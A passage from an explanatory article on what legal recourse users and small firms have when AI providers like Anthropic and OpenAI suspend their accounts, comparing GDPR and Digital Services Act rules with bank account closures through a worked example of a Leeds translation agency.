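A right to reasons also doesn't guarantee good ones. Germany's coordinator for the act received 2,033 complaints of possible violations in 2025, mainly about poorly explained suspensions and removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. When a platform won't hand over the content behind a suspension, the Appeals Centre often decides for the user by default. But its decisions don't bind the platform, which can keep the user banned.

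### Automated bans and data protection

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions when a contract requires it or the person has agreed, but the person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept these safeguards.

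A provider could avoid the rule by having an employee approve each ban, but the employee has to actually consider the case. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud, because it found that the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic part. If OpenAI did reject a detailed appeal in about a minute, as one user reported in November 2026, that user could make a similar argument.

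The user would also have to show that the ban had a significant effect on them. Uber's drivers lost their income. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude might make a comparable claim, but someone who used it for recipes probably couldn't.

People covered by the rule can ask how the software reached its decision. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said such people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the method and data used. A company that says the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. The GDPR protects only people, so a company that loses its account can't use it.

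### A small firm under both sets of rules

Suppose a translation agency in Leeds with four employees opens two accounts in June 2026, one with a bank and an API account with Anthropic that costs it £400 a month. On 1 September both companies decide to close its accounts. The bank no longer wants customers that receive most of their income from abroad. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged the agency's translations of court papers about a fraud as fraud, but Anthropic doesn't tell the agency that this is why.

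| | Bank account | API account |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest loss of access | 30 November | 1 September |
| Explanation | Detailed and specific | None guaranteed |
| Ways to object | Complaint to the bank, then the ombudsman | Appeal to Anthropic, then arbitration |
| Compensation | The ombudsman can award it | None for losses caused by a suspension |

The bank's letter gives the agency three months to find another bank. The ombudsman would probably accept the closure as a commercial decision but could award compensation if the bank had handled it badly. If the bank had reasonable grounds to suspect that the agency was helping the fraudsters, it could close the account at once without explanation.

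If Anthropic ended the contract over a breach, it would have to describe the breach and give the agency time to fix it. It avoids both duties if it suspends the agency's access instead, and it doesn't promise to explain the evidence.

If the appeal fails, the agency can send a formal notice of dispute and wait 45 days for an informal settlement. It can then take the case to a single arbitrator in Dublin. Even if the exclusion for suspensions didn't block its claim, the contract rules out lost profits and limits damages to the previous year's fees, £1,200 in this case. Some parts of these limits might not be enforceable under Irish law. The agency could also ask a court to restore its access, as Dahabshiil did with Barclays. Arbitration or a court case would probably cost far more than £1,200.

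The agency can start using another company's model the same afternoon, whereas finding a new bank could take weeks. A long notice period therefore matters less for an AI account, and if the classifier were right, it would let a fraudster continue for another 90 days. But an explanation would be just as useful as it is in banking. If Anthropic had mentioned the suspected fraud, the agency could have cleared up the mistake with one email and a copy of the court papers.

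### Unequal penalties

AI providers risk more by missing a dangerous user than by banning a harmless one. OpenAI faces dozens of claims over Tumbler Ridge. In a separate case against the company, *Doe Declaration and Exhibits A-G* (Doe, 2026) describes threats from a user who texted Doe, "Who is going to kill you?" The courts may reject these claims, but providers have to plan for the possibility of losing.

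The US government's June 2026 order on Fable 5 was similarly one-sided, since it threatened Anthropic with penalties for serving foreign nationals but not for cutting off Americans.

A provider that bans a user can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act, and up to 4 per cent under the GDPR, if it breaks the rules on matters such as giving reasons, handling complaints and making automated decisions. But a provider that bans the wrong person and explains its decision properly may have broken neither law.

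*‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* cites research suggesting that when penalties are large and the law is unclear, a company may go further than the law requires to stay safe. Clearer rules on when a provider is liable for a user's crimes could therefore prevent some wrongful bans, even without new rights for customers.

Making wrongful bans more expensive would also change the calculation. The translation agency pays Anthropic £4,800 a year. Suppose that missing a real fraudster would lead to a £10 million judgment. Ignoring other costs, Anthropic would save money by closing the account once the chance of that judgment exceeded about 1 in 2,100. If it also had to pay the agency £30,000 for a mistaken ban, the chance would have to exceed about 1 in 290:

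$$\frac{4{,}800 + 30{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{290}$$

Anthropic would then need about seven times as much suspicion before closing the account. It would keep more innocent customers, but also more dangerous ones, and guilty customers might claim compensation too. It might also stop serving small firms whose fees didn't justify the risk. A more modest rule would make the provider pay customers a fixed amount if it missed a deadline to review their appeals. This would give the provider a reason to review appeals promptly, and customers wouldn't have to prove that the ban was wrong.
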